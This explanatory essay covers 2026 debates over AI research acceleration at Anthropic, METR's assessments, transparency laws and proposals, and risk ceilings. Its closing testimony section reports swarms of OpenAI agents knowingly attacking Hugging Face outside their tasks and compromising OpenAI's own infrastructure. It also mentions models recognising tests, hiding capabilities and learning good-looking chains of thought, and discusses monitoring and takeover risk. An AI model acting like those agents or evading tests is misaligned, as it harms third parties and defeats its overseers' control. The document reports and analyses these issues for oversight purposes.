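From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

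METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

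METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was very uncertain.

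Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models on the graph undermines the argument that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued this. He also quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes forecasts of a future model's metrics. A few outsiders therefore saw an internal forecast, on the condition that Anthropic could keep it from everyone else.

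Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR had to leave out its reasons for the 80% figure, so readers have to take the number that matters most for forecasting on trust.

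The two versions of an Anthropic document from August suggest what readers may be missing. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed it.

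### What the assessment did to the forecasts

Five days after METR published its estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated them into a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure: if progress is running at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI adds about 0.7 to the original pace of 1. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. That speed-up was also five months ahead of the scenario in "AI 2027", although all the team's earlier overall estimates had put reality behind the scenario's pace.

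Speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold requires speeding up researchers by much more than 1.7-fold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments, which also need computing power. If labor and experiments matter about equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up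 the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but her assumptions are loose enough that a factor of five would not have been surprising.

All the AI Futures Project's forecasters then expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, in 2027, unless the companies deliberately slowed down. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. To check the new SAR date, they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which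 gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The METR assessment was the largest reason for the change, so the new forecasts share its weaknesses. The assessment covers one company, and mostly tasks with clear answers. If the starting figure is 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up of only 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected for the year. The forecasters had not worked out why their model had been so far off. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

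Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the case for earlier automation of AI research is now strong, because AI is better at the work than he had realized and is improving faster. He changed his view less on whether progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence, though people tended to draw the two conclusions together. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

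Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that what they saw internally pointed to short timelines, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. On this view, outsiders had already heard the conclusion and discounted it, as people reasonably do when a company talks about the power of its own product, and METR's main contribution may have been to vouch for it. Even so, the internal models changed the shape of the curve, which outsiders could not have drawn just by trusting Anthropic's staff.

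### Erdil's lower estimate

Many people were not persuaded, including Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who discussed the question with Kokotajlo three weeks later in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could improve itself enormously by using a roughly fixed stock of chips and data ever more efficiently. Erdil put the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years and did not think the evidence justified more, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and expected current weaknesses, such as the amount of data AI needs to learn something, to disappear quickly after that.

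METR's assessment does little to settle this, because it measured how fast one company was moving while its computing power was still growing. Erdil questions how far the feedback would go without that growth. He is also the one of the two who works at a frontier AI company, so the disagreement is not simply between insiders who expect AGI soon and outsiders who do not. The two men agreed that the gap between their probabilities was smaller than it sounds, and that even Erdil's figure is high enough for the world to need a plan.

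## What has been adopted, and the wider demands of 2026

When Ball and Kokotajlo published their four measures in October 2024, no American law required frontier AI companies to adopt any of them. California and New York have since passed laws that cover parts of the list, and most of the leading companies have signed a European code of practice that covers more of it. Much of the resulting information goes to officials but not to the public.

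### The four measures in law and practice

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a lighter successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model.

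This falls short of the measure on capabilities, which would require disclosure as soon as a company observed a major new capability. Under SB 53, the public learns about a model when the company releases it, and for models used only internally, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Neither law requires a company to announce a new capability in a model it still uses only internally.

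Whistleblowers have done better. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and it requires large companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem may not qualify. They also do not cover going to the press, which the "right to warn" letter had proposed as a last resort.

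Neither state requires a model spec, and OpenAI and Anthropic still publish theirs by choice. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report in which they describe each model's intended behavior, justify their conclusion that its risks are acceptable, and state what would invalidate that conclusion. This report is close to a safety case, except that the public gets at most a summary with the sensitive parts removed.

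Unlike the four measures, the code also requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. So these companies must already give a regulator a kind of internal forecast, although each company defines its own tiers and may leave the estimate out of anything it publishes.

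All these rules depend heavily on what companies choose to write in their own frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding about internal deployment. Amodei said the framework was necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Even a company that wants a stricter law has reason to promise as little as possible in a document that a state can enforce.

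### What reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest public safety arguments are the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its own safety policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on eight claims, several with supporting claims of their own. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behavior without anyone having noticed. Critics can therefore say which step of the argument fails, as Kokotajlo hoped in 2024.

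The report also contains admissions that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers an instance of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' chains of thought to grading. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for finding out what the model is doing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its misuse filters. The company had previously missed the gap, so readers of the earlier report could not have caught it.

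METR's reviews better show how much a reader can check. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from spring 2026, considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research to a dangerous degree. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 such answers would be compatible with a risk of 1% or of 49%.

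Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them by direct message and later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their answers, though it had only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title also showed employees that it was about a specific safety level, and its opening line described it as a main input to ruling that level in or out.

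METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, because Opus 4.6 had by then been public for months and nobody had credibly reported it automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Public use can't provide the same check on a model kept inside the company, and by July 2026 Anthropic had not released its most capable model.

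In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

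Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews but did not, and it redacted nothing from either. It changed the terms in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's because some safety information is too commercially sensitive or too useful to malicious actors to publish. In a Ukrainian news report, Syzov (2026) describes company laptops and office space for six researchers. Anthropic gave up its veto and said it would require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November study of research speed.

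### Total research transparency

By then Kokotajlo's group was asking for something far more radical. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this "Plan A". It doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but predicts that the effects in the story would follow if they did.

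Neither country would sign such a deal on trust, so each government has to see how the other's AI companies use their computing power. Inspectors could in principle do this in private, but the group prefers total research transparency, under which nearly all frontier AI research becomes public. A cheater would then have to fool everyone who might examine the records, which would probably be much harder than fooling a small, overworked team of government auditors.

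Companies would keep two kinds of datacenter. One kind would only run approved models for customers. The other would host all training and experiments, and its code, prompts and the AIs' chains of thought would be open to anyone who requested them. Members of the public could buy computing time there and run the same experiments as the companies' own researchers, including on partly trained models. Kokotajlo's 2025 essay had proposed monitored access for ten thousand outside researchers, and this plan would also admit competitors.

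Model weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay locked, and not even the developers could look at the weights. To make theft harder, the research datacenters would be limited to sending out about one megabyte per second in total, and a copy of everything they sent would be public. Sending a terabyte would take about twelve days, so the cap alone might not prevent theft, but it would give other people time to notice.

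The group compares this with two less open arrangements that also let AI research continue, and guesses how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under each.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | nearly everything except weights and some data | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | reports that both governments have approved, weights bound for customer datacenters, and the researchers themselves | about 47% |
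| Algorithmic security | only weights bound for customer datacenters; researchers and auditors stay on site | about 14% |

A fourth option, banning research that needs a lot of computing power, would leave almost nothing new to leak. The group calls the percentages very rough and says its members are not security experts. The 47% is high because researchers can memorize an idea and take it with them. If the estimates are roughly right, full openness is only 20 percentage points worse than a filtered system that already needs guards and censors. But the estimates leave out timing, and a secret project gains more from an idea on the day of its discovery than a year later.

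The group accepts the leaks because it thinks bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects. Officials will have to decide which algorithms are too risky to allow. If only the companies' employees understand the evidence, officials will depend on advice from people with a large stake in the decision. Publishing the evidence lets academics and rival companies point out mistakes.

Openness would also change what companies want to work on. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable chains of thought, but each company has a reason to develop models whose reasoning people can't read, because a competitor might do it first and gain an advantage. Companies would have little reason to develop such models if every competitor could see and copy the result immediately. Openness would also make it harder to train hidden agendas into a model, since outsiders could trace how the developer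 had trained it.

Cotra (2026) supports the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*, drawing on her experience at METR preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to send each company a questionnaire in which every question was obviously connected to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, and all four companies answered no. It couldn't ask a company simply to describe its training process, though the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a handful of people at METR could discuss them. When more colleagues saw the material, they raised many new considerations.

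She does not expect governments to adopt it. They would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Her job is to build a more limited system based on outside auditors, which she thinks is more likely.

The AI Futures Project expects opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch. It also concedes that companies might avoid safety research whose results would embarrass them, because they could no longer hide the results.

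Ball's 2024 worry about weaker incentives to invest applies less here, since Plan A is meant to slow the search for better algorithms. His worry about national security remains serious, because China would keep everything it had learned if it left the deal after a few years. The group itself finds total research transparency less attractive for the United States acting alone than as part of an international agreement.

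### A legal limit on estimated risk

In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposed steps the government could take domestically. One of these steps comes closer to mandatory catastrophe estimates than anything Kokotajlo had supported in 2024.

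The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as an employee at each company. Each assessor would estimate the chance that each company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. A weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a legal ceiling. A company near the ceiling could slow down, switch to a safer design that needs ten times the computing power, or withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving. The group likes the proposal because it would reward anything that lowers the risk.

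In its example, getting from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of takeover. Regulation could cut that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, there are 3 × 18 = 54 company-months to get through. If each carries an independent 1% risk of takeover, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, close to the 40% target.

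The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% chance spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and for a far worse event. Even so, the group thinks companies might find 1% extremely difficult to achieve when their systems are changing so fast.

Small errors in the monthly figure greatly change the total. If the true risk were 0.5% a month, the total over the period would be 24%. If it were 2%, the total would be 66%, not much better than the 75% with no regulation. Assessors would learn little from experience, because even at 2% a month there would be a one-in-three chance that all three companies got through the 18 months without a takeover. An airline regulator can learn from crashes and near misses. Assessors could learn from smaller incidents,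 but they would have to judge how far those incidents were from a takeover.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why that judgment is hard. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that a model learned to pass them in training. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check their reasoning. The ceiling would give legal force to a few people's judgment before that evidence existed.

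The average estimate would also depend heavily on which assessors the government appointed. Forecasters who consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely would probably give the same company a much lower number than Kokotajlo would. The AI Futures Project worries that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, and that nobody could prove an assessor's judgment was biased. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe. The group also notes that METR's existing report on frontier risk gives no numerical estimates.

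Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that suitable assessors exist. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that they have close social ties to employees of the companies they examine, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. A law could fix the last problem. It could also require stricter independence, but that might rule out many of the people who know enough to do the work.

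For these reasons, the group would start with rules that auditors can enforce through measurement. One is a temporary pause. Another would require companies to devote, for example, 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. A third would bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Risk estimates might still have legal force when assessors with very different starting views agree that a company is far over the limit, but they could not justify treating a company with an estimated risk of 1.2% differently from one at 0.8%.

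### Kokotajlo's Senate testimony

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee that companies had about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. He said people would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was going on. He also expected misalignment to become harder to notice, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and their chains of thought are becoming less informative.

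He made two immediate recommendations. One was to cut the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development from around half, by his estimate, to something like 10%. The other was to "dramatically improve transparency into the AI industry". In his five-minute statement, he did not ask for companies' forecasts or specify what they should publish.

His example was an incident in which about a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents knew this was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway, despite some alignment training and reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. There had been several such swarms, and at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR was allowed to investigate only one of the incidents, with six days on site. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating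 a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was unusually open. Its appendix described the methods but left out the prompts and code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could judge what the findings meant about as well as she could. But by the time Kokotajlo testified, METR had not been able to do the same for the other swarms.
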